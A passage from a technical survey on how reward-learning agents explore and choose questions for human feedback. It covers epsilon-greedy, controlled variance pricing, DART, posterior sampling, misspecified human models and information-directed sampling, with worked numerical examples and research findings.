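A random action may be harmful, and epsilon-greedy does not screen out the harmful ones. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second with ε = 0.01, and one random action in a thousand causes serious damage. The robot takes 360 random actions an hour, so it causes such damage about once every three hours. A smaller ε delays learning as much as it delays the damage. The schedule with the logarithmic guarantee would be worse at first, because it begins by choosing entirely at random.

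Random exploration can also waste people's time. With 100 options and ε = 0.1, the learner tries each neglected option about once in 1,000 rounds. Many random behaviours are obviously bad, so the learner gains very little information from people's responses to them.

Designers can restrict which actions the learner tries at random, for example by letting the coffee robot vary its distance from the laptop but never its grip on the mug. *Sampling Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning through Preference-Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2022) uses a softer restriction, in which the learner draws random actions in proportion to its learned preferences instead of uniformly. Both approaches reduce the number of pointless trials. But the learner still stalls if it has underestimated a good action that is now excluded or rarely drawn. A restriction is safest when it is based on knowledge of which actions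 cause irreversible harm, rather than on the learner's own estimate of which actions are good.

Exploring in simulation removes the physical danger. A bad molecule on a computer harms nobody, and people can judge a simulated robot's crash from a video. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly separates exploration from feedback. Its algorithm first collects behaviours that cover the relevant combinations of features, and people compare them only afterwards, so nobody has to supervise the exploration. However, the simulator must contain whatever the learner is wrong about. For example, a learner can't find out about lava by driving at random in a simulator that has none.

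Randomising only the questions is the safest option when people can judge a behaviour from a description or a recording, but it does not reduce the demand on their attention. Eberhard and colleagues compared ways of choosing 800 molecules for true scoring and found that choosing those on which three reward models disagreed most worked better overall than choosing at random, although they note that random choice can work well in some applications.

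### Forcing choices to vary

Exploration does not have to be random. In controlled variance pricing, den Boer and Zwart's method for sellers, the seller charges the price that looks best unless past prices have become too similar. The rule requires the variance of all prices so far to stay above c·t^(a−1), where t is the number of periods, and c and a are constants with a between 0 and 1. If the best-looking price would break this rule, the seller charges the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average past price. The interval extends on each side by

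√(c · [(t+1)^a − t^a] · (t+1)/t).

With c = 1 and a = 1/2, this is 0.22 after 100 periods and 0.07 after 10,000. The seller therefore never stops experimenting, but the experiments become steadily smaller.

The seller from the previous section was stuck at a price of 4, where both possible demand curves predict sales of 6. The taboo interval might force the seller to charge 4.22 instead. At that price, the curves predict sales of 5.56 and 5.89, so each sale provides a little evidence about which curve is correct. Under the seller's current belief, the change lowers expected revenue from 24 by only 0.07.

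A larger value of the constant a makes the estimates converge faster but keeps the price further from the apparent optimum. Den Boer and Zwart prove that regret over T periods grows no faster than T^a + T^(1−a) · log T if a is above 1/2. Values just above 1/2 therefore give regret close to √T. Keskin and Zeevi prove that no policy can do better than √T in general when the seller knows neither parameter of a linear demand curve.

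Keskin and Zeevi also show that two conditions are enough for nearly this performance. The squared differences between past prices and their average must add up to at least a constant times √t, and the squared departures from the best-looking price must add up to no more than a constant times √t. A seller can meet both without a taboo interval by charging two fixed test prices about √t times each in the first t periods. Each price is then tested about 10 times in the first 100 periods and 100 times in the first 10,000.

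Den Boer and Zwart simulated controlled variance pricing on six types of demand, with 10,000 random cases of each. Over 1,000 periods, it lost between 0.2% and 5% of the best possible revenue, depending on the type of demand and the value of c. It beat a method with scheduled test prices on five of the six types, though Den Boer and Zwart caution that they had not fully tuned the competing method.

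They suggest extending the idea to other decisions by choosing the action that looks best, subject to a minimum spread among past actions. For a robot, this could mean small, predictable changes in speed or distance, which are easier to keep safe than uniformly random movements. The robot would have to vary every relevant feature, since changes in speed provide no information about preferences over distance. The approach also works only if nearby options are informative about distant ones. It has no obvious use when the choice is between two unrelated options, or when the laptop is too far from the robot's path for small variations to matter.

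## Simulated noise: in actions, in the learned reward and in the modelled person

Controlled variance pricing uses a fixed rule to keep choices varied. Other methods use random noise, which a designer can add to the learner's actions, to the reward function it acts on, or to its model of the person. Noise in the actions or the reward function changes the behaviour people see and therefore what they give feedback on. Noise in the model of the person changes how the learner interprets answers, but it affects which questions the learner asks only if the learner chooses them by predicting the answers.

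### Disturbing the actions

Control engineers often add small random disturbances, called dither, to the signals that drive a machine. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that this practice arose because the best controller for an estimated model could take the real system into regions where it was unstable. The data need to vary enough to determine the model, a condition called persistence of excitation. Independent noise in every control signal can meet this condition because it can push the system in any direction. The random nudges that free Keskin and Zeevi's learner work in the same way.

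DART applies the idea to imitation learning, in which a robot copies a human supervisor's controls. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot that drifts off the demonstrated path has few examples of how to get back. In an earlier method, DAgger, the robot acts and the supervisor labels what it should have done, but this is tedious for the supervisor and can put the robot in dangerous states. DART instead adds noise to the supervisor's controls during the demonstration, which forces the supervisor to show how to recover.

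The noise should resemble the errors the trained robot will make. DART trains a robot on the first demonstrations, measures how its controls differ from the supervisor's, and gives the noise the same pattern. It then scales the noise so that the total expected squared disturbance over a demonstration equals α, the designer's guess at the robot's final error. Suppose the robot's squared error averages 0.04 sideways and 0.01 vertically at each of 100 steps, for a total of 5. If α is 10, DART sets the noise variances to twice those averages, 0.08 and 0.02.

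In a simulated task with a humanoid body, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward during training by 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the supervisor. When four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and grasp a target, DART performed 62% better on average than plain copying. Laskey and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise does not change how the supervisor behaves, but they acknowledge that this may be false for people. A later method, *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), builds on DART to learn more flexible policies.

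DART learns a policy rather than a reward function. A reward learner could also benefit from feedback in a wider range of situations, but DART matches the noise to the robot's copying errors rather than to its uncertainty about what people want. If the coffee robot copies its supervisor well, the disturbances are small and the mug still never comes near the laptop.

### Perturbing the estimate

A learner can also add noise to its estimate of the reward and then choose the option with the highest noisy estimate. In the two-option example, A is worth 0.6 and B has a mean of 0.5, so the learner tries B if the noise on B's estimate is above 0.1. The table shows the results for Gaussian noise of different sizes. The last column is for the case where the noise stays the same after the learner finds out what B is worth.

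| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of trying B each round | Average wait for the first try | Average loss per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 44 rounds | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 3.2 rounds | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 2.4 rounds | 0.077 |

Small noise delays the first try, and large noise keeps causing mistakes after the learner knows both values. A standard deviation of 0.2 keeps both problems small, but to choose it the designer would need to know roughly how far apart the options' values are, as with the schedule for ε.

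The learner's belief is a better guide to how much noise to add. Before the first try, B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, so the belief has a standard deviation of 0.5. After the try, the standard deviation is 0. Noise that matched it would be large when the learner needs to explore and then disappear.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, takes its noise from the learner's belief about the reward. The learner samples a reward function from that belief, acts as if the function were true, then updates the belief and samples again. It therefore chooses each action with the probability, under its current belief, that the action is best.

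In the two-option example, the learner draws a value of 1 for B half the time, so it tries B with probability 0.5 each round until it knows B's value. Over T rounds, it earns on average 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ᵀ) less than a learner that knows B's value from the start. It earns about 7.5 in 10 rounds, compared with 7.7 for trying B at once and 6.0 for the mean-belief policy. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 799.5, while the best of the three values of ε in the previous section earns 775.4. Posterior sampling earns more because it stops exploring once the learner has tried B.

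Posterior sampling also keeps the robot from getting stuck hedging with mixed batches of office supplies. A specialised batch is best under every sample, and one such batch is enough to reveal which item the person values.

In longer tasks, the learner needs to keep the same draw for a while. Suppose half the draws favour walking ten steps down a corridor and the other half favour turning back. A learner that draws once at the start reaches the end with probability 1/2, but one that redraws before every step reaches it with probability 1/1,024. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* therefore recommends acting on a randomly drawn value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each action in each situation. Because the draw has to be plausible given the data, the learner, unlike an epsilon-greedy one, stops trying actions that the data show are bad.

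### Approximating a draw from the belief

The exact belief is often impractical to compute, but a learner can get a similar effect by fitting its estimate to altered data. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) does this for rewards between 0 and 1. The learner first tries every option once. Before each later choice, it adds *a* made-up rewards for every real one in each option's record, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. It then picks the option with the highest average.

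Suppose the better of a doctor's two treatments fails on its first two patients, while the other cures half of its patients. If a = 0.5, the doctor adds one coin toss to the two failures, so the better treatment's average is at most 1/3. The other treatment's average, including its own coin tosses, settles near 1/2, and the doctor almost certainly never tries the better one again. If a = 2, the doctor adds four tosses. With probability 1/16 they all come up 1 and raise the average to 4/6, so the doctor soon tries the better treatment again. As real results accumulate, the average of the tosses varies less and the doctor explores less.

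Kveton and colleagues prove that regret grows at most logarithmically if a is above 2. The guarantee is weak when a is just above 2 because it contains the factor exp(16/(a − 2)), which is e¹⁶⁰ at a = 2.1, though they think this factor is much larger than necessary. In their simulations with ten options and 10,000 rounds, a = 1.1 was competitive with posterior sampling, but with a = 0.5 regret grew linearly on problems with all-or-nothing rewards.

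*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) extends the method to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and to the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. But adding noise to past data cannot create uncertainty about a feature that never varied in those data. If the robot has never encountered lava, its estimate of the lava weight stays at zero in every draw, regardless of the coin tosses.

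This problem requires noise in the prior as well. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to draw weights θ from the belief by minimising

Σ (yᵢ + noiseᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/λ)·‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here xᵢ are the features of an observation and yᵢ is the observed reward. The added noise has the same variance σ² as the noise in real observations, and θ₀ is a random draw from the prior, which has variance λ. They prove that if both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, the result is an exact draw from the updated belief. If no observation bears on a weight, the first term has no effect on it and its value is the draw from the prior. With σ² = λ = 1 and observations that each measure a single weight directly, the standard deviation of the draws for a weight falls from 1 with no data to 0.5 after 3 observations of it and 0.1 after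 99.

With neural networks, the usual approximation is an ensemble, a group of models trained on different versions of the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that picks one network from the ensemble at random at the start of each attempt and follows it to the end. This agent learned faster than standard methods on most of the Atari games tested.

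The members of an ensemble can still agree by accident about things they have never seen. If every reward so far was zero, they may all predict zero everywhere, and the agent then has no reason to explore. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer fix this by adding a different random network to each member and never training it. Training the members makes the combined predictions agree where there are data, but they can still disagree elsewhere. The proof covers only the linear case, so the support for using the method with neural networks is experimental, including a large experiment in the next section.

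### Noise that does not follow uncertainty

Some common sources of randomness are poor substitutes for a belief. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a neural network, and some researchers have treated the resulting variation in its predictions as uncertainty. Osband and colleagues show that if the dropout rate is fixed, copying every data point a hundred times leaves this variation unchanged, so the noise need not shrink as evidence accumulates. A later version adjusts the rate to the data but does not guarantee how quickly the noise will shrink.

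Randomness in an option's outcomes is also different from uncertainty about their average. Suppose a learner has tried an option thousands of times and knows that it gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5, so option A, worth 0.6, is better. A learner that draws a possible reward instead of a possible average would choose the worse option half the time, and would lose an average of 0.05 per round forever.

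### Danger and unasked questions

Posterior sampling directs exploration towards whatever the learner knows least about, which can be dangerous. If the belief about the lava weight is symmetric around zero, half of the sampled reward functions make lava attractive, and the robot may drive towards it. A designer can avoid this by excluding irreversible actions or giving unfamiliar terrain a negative prior, but only if someone has anticipated lava or unfamiliar terrain.

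Posterior sampling also gives the learner no reason to ask a question when asking carries a penalty, because it treats each sampled reward function as certain, which leaves nothing to learn from the answer. In the career grid, where the true reward function is equally likely to favour money or the stethoscope, a sampling agent goes for one of them without asking a parent. Its average reward is 2.65, compared with 4.9 for the mean-belief agent and 5.2 for an agent that asks. In a single attempt, random choices reduce reward and the agent has no time left to use what they reveal.

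The method is more useful when the learner will ask for a comparison anyway. In *Active RLHF via Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), the learner draws two reward functions from its belief, works out the best behaviour under each, and asks a person which is better. These behaviours are less likely to be nearly identical than two options from a mean-belief policy. For the coffee robot, two independent draws recommend different routes with probability 0.5 when the belief is evenly split, and 0.18 when the learner is 90% sure of one reward function. The learner could redraw until the routes differ to avoid wasting the question.

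Agnihotri and colleagues approximate the draws by giving each past answer a random weight of 0 or 1 and pulling the fitted reward towards random values from the prior. In two simulated control tasks, their method had lower regret than two competitors, though one of them could not use the comparisons collected beforehand. The method kept this advantage when the simulated person was either more or less reliable than the learner assumed, but its performance declined as the mismatch grew.

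### When a noisy person reveals more than a perfect one

The remaining kind of noise is in the learner's model of the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a person's mistakes can make their feedback more informative. In their example, one option is worth θ and another is worth 0. The learner knows only that θ is a whole number between 1 and some maximum. A perfectly rational person always picks the first option, so their choices contain no information about θ. A noisily rational person picks it more often the larger θ is, so a learner that knows both the exact probability of that choice and the person's reliability β can work out θ.

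The proposition measures the information in the person's exact choice probabilities, which a real learner can only estimate from many choices. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and β is 1. The person picks the first option with probability 0.73 if θ is 1 and 0.88 if θ is 2. One choice provides 0.026 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify θ, and the learner needs roughly 70 choices to tell the two values apart with a 5% risk of error.

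Noise helps in this example because both values of θ rank the options in the same order and differ only in how much better one option is. This difference matters because a mean-belief policy's choices depend on both the size of a possible gain and its probability. If the candidate reward functions rank the options differently, a perfect person is more informative than a noisy one. In the two-option example, a perfect person's comparison of A and B would provide one bit, while a noisily rational answer provides 0.045 bits.

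Other predictable flaws can have the same effect as noise. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who had one of four reward functions, each with a different preference for speed, and who planned only a few steps ahead. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preference, so their behaviour provided only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats of information about which reward function they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if their preference for speed was strong enough, and their behaviour provided 0.70 nats. The learner can benefit from this only if it correctly models how the driver plans.

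The assumed noise can also change the learner's questions. If the self-driving car models its user as perfectly reliable, it has good reason to compare merging at 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but if it models the user as noisily rational, it would do better to compare speeds further apart. A mean-belief policy does not calculate how informative a question will be, so the assumed noise affects its behaviour only through how it updates on the answers it happens to receive.

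### Noise that only corrupts the answers

Researchers also add noise to simulated feedback to test whether a learner can cope with mistakes. This noise does not create exploration. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) simulated a person who scores each complete attempt at a task on a four- or six-level scale. The agent had to collect three coins on a grid and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. In some runs, random scores replaced a fixed share of the simulated person's scores, and the agent learned more slowly as this share increased.

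A short calculation shows why such noise slows learning without reversing it. With four levels, from 0 to 3, a purely random score averages 1.5. If a share q of the scores is random, an attempt with a true average of R receives

(1 − q)·R + 1.5·q

on average. Better attempts still get higher scores, but the differences shrink by a factor of 1 − q. If half the scores are random, the agent needs about four times as many to detect the same difference. The agent's exploration comes from other parts of the design, including a bonus that it adds to its estimated scores and that shrinks as it sees more attempts.

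An error that repeats in every answer is worse than a random one, because more answers do not average it out. Agnihotri and colleagues include both kinds in their model of the person, who makes random mistakes and also has a slightly wrong idea of the true reward. A learner that asks the same person enough questions learns their version of the reward very precisely, including the error.

### When real people err differently

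A model of the person can have the right error rate and still be wrong about how mistakes happen. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a noisily rational simulated teacher, which mostly errs on close comparisons, with one that gives the wrong answer at random in 10% or 15% of cases, however clear the comparison.

Suppose one option is better by 4 and the person gives the wrong answer an extra 10% of the time. The better option then wins 89% of comparisons instead of 98%. A learner that models all errors as ordinary noisy choice estimates the difference at about 2. For a true difference of 1, it estimates 0.8. Large differences are therefore underestimated more than small ones, which can change what a mean-belief policy does even though every option keeps its rank.

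Mistaken assumptions about the person's options can do more damage. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that does not account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward function, of the options the robot assumes were available, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite function.

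How accurate does the model need to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in it can lead to a large error in the learned reward. However, their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result:

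expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's actual and assumed choice probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. The bound requires the log-probability to curve downwards everywhere, which rules out, for example, an action that becomes less likely and then more likely again as the reward for something else increases.

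Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal flying was wrong about where they were trying to land, and its error fell as its model came closer to their actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

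Chan and colleagues were less optimistic. They simulated people with large biases and found that treating these people as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. The two results are compatible, since a bound proportional to the model's error allows large errors when the model is far off. Chan and colleagues also found that identifying the right type of bias often helped, even if the learner got the bias's strength wrong.

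### Recent tests of simulated people

Simulated mistakes are still standard in this research. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a set of scripted teachers from 2021, who may choose noisily, answer wrongly by accident, skip a question or call two behaviours equal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to several types of feedback, but cautions that this may underestimate human error, such as misclicks.

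Real answers can differ greatly from these scripts. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's comparisons contradicted the benchmark's reward function in 60% of cases on one dataset of a simulated robot hand and 55% on another. The paper treats this as noise. But random answers would contradict the reward function only about half the time, so people may have been judging something the benchmark's reward leaves out.

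Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared errors spread evenly over all of a teacher's comparisons with errors that depend on what the teacher is comparing. They used three simulated walking and running tasks and a learner called RIME, which tries to filter out wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the second type of error led to worse performance in 20 of 24 cases, though many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

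The effect depends on which comparisons the teacher gets wrong. Errors about similar behaviours can do little harm, because their rewards are similar too. When a small vision-language model acted as the teacher in a pole-balancing task, it gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly about similar images. The learner reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. But a larger model with 7% errors led to a worse return than random errors did, −158 against −22, although this was a single run.

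Errors often did much more harm when they fell on the comparisons the learner's reward model was least certain about. With 30% of the answers wrong, the return in the running task was 182 when the errors fell on these comparisons and 473 when they fell at random. With 40% wrong, the returns were 2 and 309. A learner with a mistaken belief depends on the answers to these uncertain comparisons to correct it.

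Filtering can make the problem worse. RIME keeps answers close to its current reward model's predictions and reverses some of the others. If the model is confidently wrong, the filter may reject or reverse the correct answers that would fix it, so learning can stall even when the feedback is informative. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that RIME was often not the best choice. In the running task, at least one method without a filter did better than RIME in 94% of the cases they tried.

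## Choosing queries for what they can teach

Random choices and added noise make useful feedback more likely, but they do not depend on how valuable that feedback would be. A learner can instead estimate how much a trial or question would improve its later decisions and weigh that improvement against the drawbacks.

### Planning over beliefs

The exact method treats the learner's belief as part of the situation it plans for. Let V(b) be the highest expected total reward that a learner with belief b can achieve, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each later round. Then

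V(b) = max over actions of { expected reward under b + γ · E[V(new belief)] }.

The mean-belief policy maximises only the first term. The second term is the value of deciding later with whatever the learner has found out by then. If γ is 0, the second term disappears, so the mean-belief policy is the exact solution for a learner that gives later rounds no weight.

In the two-option example, where A is worth 0.6 and B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, trying B lowers expected reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.2 in each later round. If there are at least two rounds, the learner should try B immediately, because each round of delay loses 0.2 in expected reward.

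With discounting and no final round, the later gains add up to 0.2 · γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.1 only if γ > 1/3. A learner with a lower discount factor is right to pick A forever, even though it never learns whether B is better.

A more patient learner will try B at a lower probability of success, but that probability can still be too low. Suppose the learner believes that B is worth 1 with a probability p below 0.6. Trying B then lowers expected reward by 0.6 − p in the current round and raises it by 0.4p in each later round. The trial is worthwhile if p is above 0.43 when γ is 0.5, above 0.13 when γ is 0.9, and above 0.015 when γ is 0.99. The mean-belief policy tries B only if p is above 0.6.

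### Optimal learners that stop short of the truth

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that this can also happen when a single trial is not conclusive. *Economists' Models of Learning* (Sobel, 2000) describes the result using a decision-maker who has two ways to do a daily job. Each way succeeds with an unknown probability, and she sees only the result of the one she used. If she discounts the future, and the two probabilities are independent and continuously distributed, the optimal policy switches between the two ways only finitely many times and then stays with one for good, sometimes the worse one. More trials could reveal the mistake, but she expects too little later benefit from them to make up for the immediate loss.

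Easley and Kiefer (1988) later proved that under general conditions an optimal learner's belief converges, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem. Sobel summarises work by Aghion and colleagues on when learning is complete. This happens, for example, if the learner doesn't discount future payoffs and loses almost nothing by experimenting. It also happens if the learner knows that the payoff function is smooth and has no separate peaks, because it can then find out from small experiments, which lose it little, whether a bigger change would help. But a learner that relies on an assumption like this can do badly if the assumption is false.

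The seller stuck at a price of 4 shows why small experiments are not always worthwhile. Knowing which demand curve is correct would raise expected revenue from 24 to 27 per period. If the seller changes the price by d, the immediate loss is 1.5d², and the two curves' predictions differ by 1.5d. The evidence from one period is proportional to the square of that difference, so a smaller experiment reduces the loss and the evidence in the same proportion. A patient seller should still experiment, but one that discounts the future heavily enough should stay at 4. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) studies such learning traps for a Bayesian decision-maker with one uninformative action, and gives conditions under which results for a discount factor of zero extend to small positive discount factors.

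These results depend on the options' quality staying the same. Sobel considers a small, constant probability that the quality of one option is redrawn. If that option was worth trying at first, it is worth trying repeatedly, because old evidence about it gradually stops being relevant. He notes that both people and mice tend to keep switching in experiments of this kind, which may be a good habit in natural settings. In the two-option example, a mean-belief policy never tries B again after a bad result, because B's mean value drifts back up towards 0.5 but never reaches 0.6. If people's tastes change, a learner that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep checking them, unlike one that follows a mean-belief policy.

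A stall is thus a mistake only if the benefits of the feedback would have outweighed the drawbacks of getting it, which depends on how much weight the designer gives to the future.

### Asking instead of trying

Often the learner can ask about B instead of trying it. Suppose a person can reliably tell the learner B's value before the first round, but asking reduces the learner's total reward by c. Over T rounds, the learner then earns 0.8T − c on average, compared with 0.8T − 0.3 if it finds out by trying B. Asking is better if c is less than 0.3, the difference in average first-round reward between trying B blindly and choosing with full knowledge. If there is only one round, trying B to learn its value is never worthwhile, but asking still helps if c is less than 0.2.

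A noisy answer is worth much less. Suppose the learner can ask a noisily rational person to compare A and B once, before the first round. As in earlier sections, the answer either raises the probability that B is worth 1 from 0.50 to 0.63 or lowers it to 0.38, an information gain of 0.045 bits. The table shows what this answer is worth to a learner that plans ahead.

| Rounds left | Without the answer | After the answer "B" | After the answer "A" | Value of the answer |
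|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose A | Choose B | Choose A | 0.013 |
| 2 | Try B first | Try B first | Choose A twice | 0.033 |
| 3 or more | Try B first | Try B first | Try B first | 0 |

A question is worth giving up reward for only if some answer would change what the learner does. With three or more rounds left, the learner should try B whatever the person says, so it should give up no reward for the answer, even though the information gain is the same in every row.

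The same answer is worth about 1.1 over ten rounds to a mean-belief policy, which would otherwise never try B. But the policy can't take this value into account, so the designer has to schedule the question.

### Planning with a person who responds

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person also makes choices and may behave differently because the robot is learning. Although each party must reason about the other, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem reduces to planning for a single decision-maker who cannot see the person's preferences. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

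The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both parties can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible preference θ. The person applies the rule to her real preference, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. Any pair of policies in the original game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same total reward. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. Neither party needs a bonus for teaching or learning, because teaching and learning already increase the reward they share.

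The reduced problem is still hard. In the office-supplies example, the person has three possible first moves, so if θ could take ten values, the coordinator would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from for that move alone. Looking further ahead multiplies the work. If a learner can choose from ten questions with two possible answers each, planning five questions ahead involves 20⁵, or 3.2 million, branches.

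*AssistanceZero* showed in 2025 that approximate planning can work in a much larger game. An assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong one. PPO did badly. Early in training, its clearest signal was that its own changes tended to be wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help, it contributed only 7% of the house.

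The new algorithm uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and a tree search that uses both predictions to compare possible courses of action. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. These results are good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a goal can be practical, but weaker evidence about choosing questions, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them.

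Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. In each round of their game, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They compare the algorithm with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With ten preferences and three actions for each party, there are about 1.6 million pairs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of preferences.

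They give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total shortfall from that level grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, or √T if the two parties agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false. This explains why practical methods must approximate in general. However, the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and it assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round, while a learner with only comparisons doesn't see the reward.

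### The most informative question

The usual shortcut is to choose one question at a time instead of making a long-term plan. The learner calculates how much information about the reward function it would gain from each possible question, then asks the one with the highest gain. This avoids the stall that occurs when a learner asks only about the behaviour it currently rates highest.

But as the comparison of A and B showed, a query's information gain is different from its usefulness. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many sets of reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so it is wasteful to find out exactly which set is right. If the coffee robot is unsure how much its user dislikes noise, but all its routes are equally quiet, a question about noise could have a high information gain without changing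 the robot's route.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure of how closely two reward functions agree, for example whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same way. The learner then asks the question that should make two reward functions drawn from its updated belief agree most closely, on average. Ordinary information gain is a special case. The set of behaviours can come from the place where the robot will work, even if all the questions are about a simulator. In tests with simulated people who gave the right answer about 95% of the time, the method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to new domains. This benefit requires the designer to have a reasonable idea of what the new domain will contain.

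### Information that could change the policy

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues focus on finding a good policy. In their introductory example, a robot collects food for a person and can make only four moves. It doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods. Two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask about only the apple and the corn, whereas learning the whole reward function would require asking about all four foods.

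The method has two steps. The learner first draws reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each. From these candidates, it picks the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks the question that maximises

information gain about [value of π₁ − value of π₂].

Suppose the person's likings for the foods are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference between the two routes then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Ratings of the cherry and pear don't change it. The algorithm uses uncertainty to choose its questions. When the questions are over, it returns a policy that is optimal for the mean reward, in line with the theorem about the end of learning.

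In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions about the reward, this method had a regret of 2.2, compared with 15 for random questions and 17 for questions chosen for information gain about the reward. The learner first asked about clips near the starting position, then about clips farther along as its policy improved, while the other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. In a simple driving task, however, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Across eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few. It also took about 40 hours in one corridor task, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods.

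Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not learn a reward that generalises, because it is designed for a single environment. If removing a wall let the robot reach the pear, the robot would know nothing about the pear beyond its prior. For a learner that will later meet new situations, some of the questions that seem unnecessary may be the important ones. Ellis and colleagues' method can include them if the designer adds such situations to the comparison set.

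### Paying for answers

Neither method determines when a question is worth the penalty for asking it. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) includes this penalty in the problem. The learner faces several options with unknown outcomes, and the value of each outcome depends on a person's unknown preferences. The learner sees outcomes but never rewards. It can use a round to ask the person about an option, which carries a penalty of 1, while every other action has an expected reward of at least 0.

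As in the career grid, neither a mean-belief policy nor posterior sampling ever asks, and in this problem posterior sampling keeps choosing options uniformly at random. Asking at a fixed rate forever makes regret grow linearly, just as a constant ε does. A learner that asks for a fixed period and then stops also has linear regret, because it may have settled on the wrong option and can no longer find out.

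Information-directed sampling sets the probability of each action so as to minimise the information ratio,

(expected loss this round)² / (information gain this round),

where the loss is relative to the best action under the true reward. The learner accepts a larger loss only if it brings enough information, and it never needs to mix more than two actions.

In the ordinary two-option example, choosing A has an expected loss of 0.2 and yields no information, while choosing B has an expected loss of 0.3 and yields one bit. Always picking B gives the lowest ratio, so the learner tries B immediately. Over ten rounds it earns 7.7, the same as the exact solution, while posterior sampling earns 7.5.

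Now suppose the learner cannot see rewards and can find out what B is worth only by asking, which takes a whole round and costs 1. A question then has a loss of 1.8. If the learner asks with probability q and otherwise chooses A, the ratio is

(0.2 + 1.6q)² / q,

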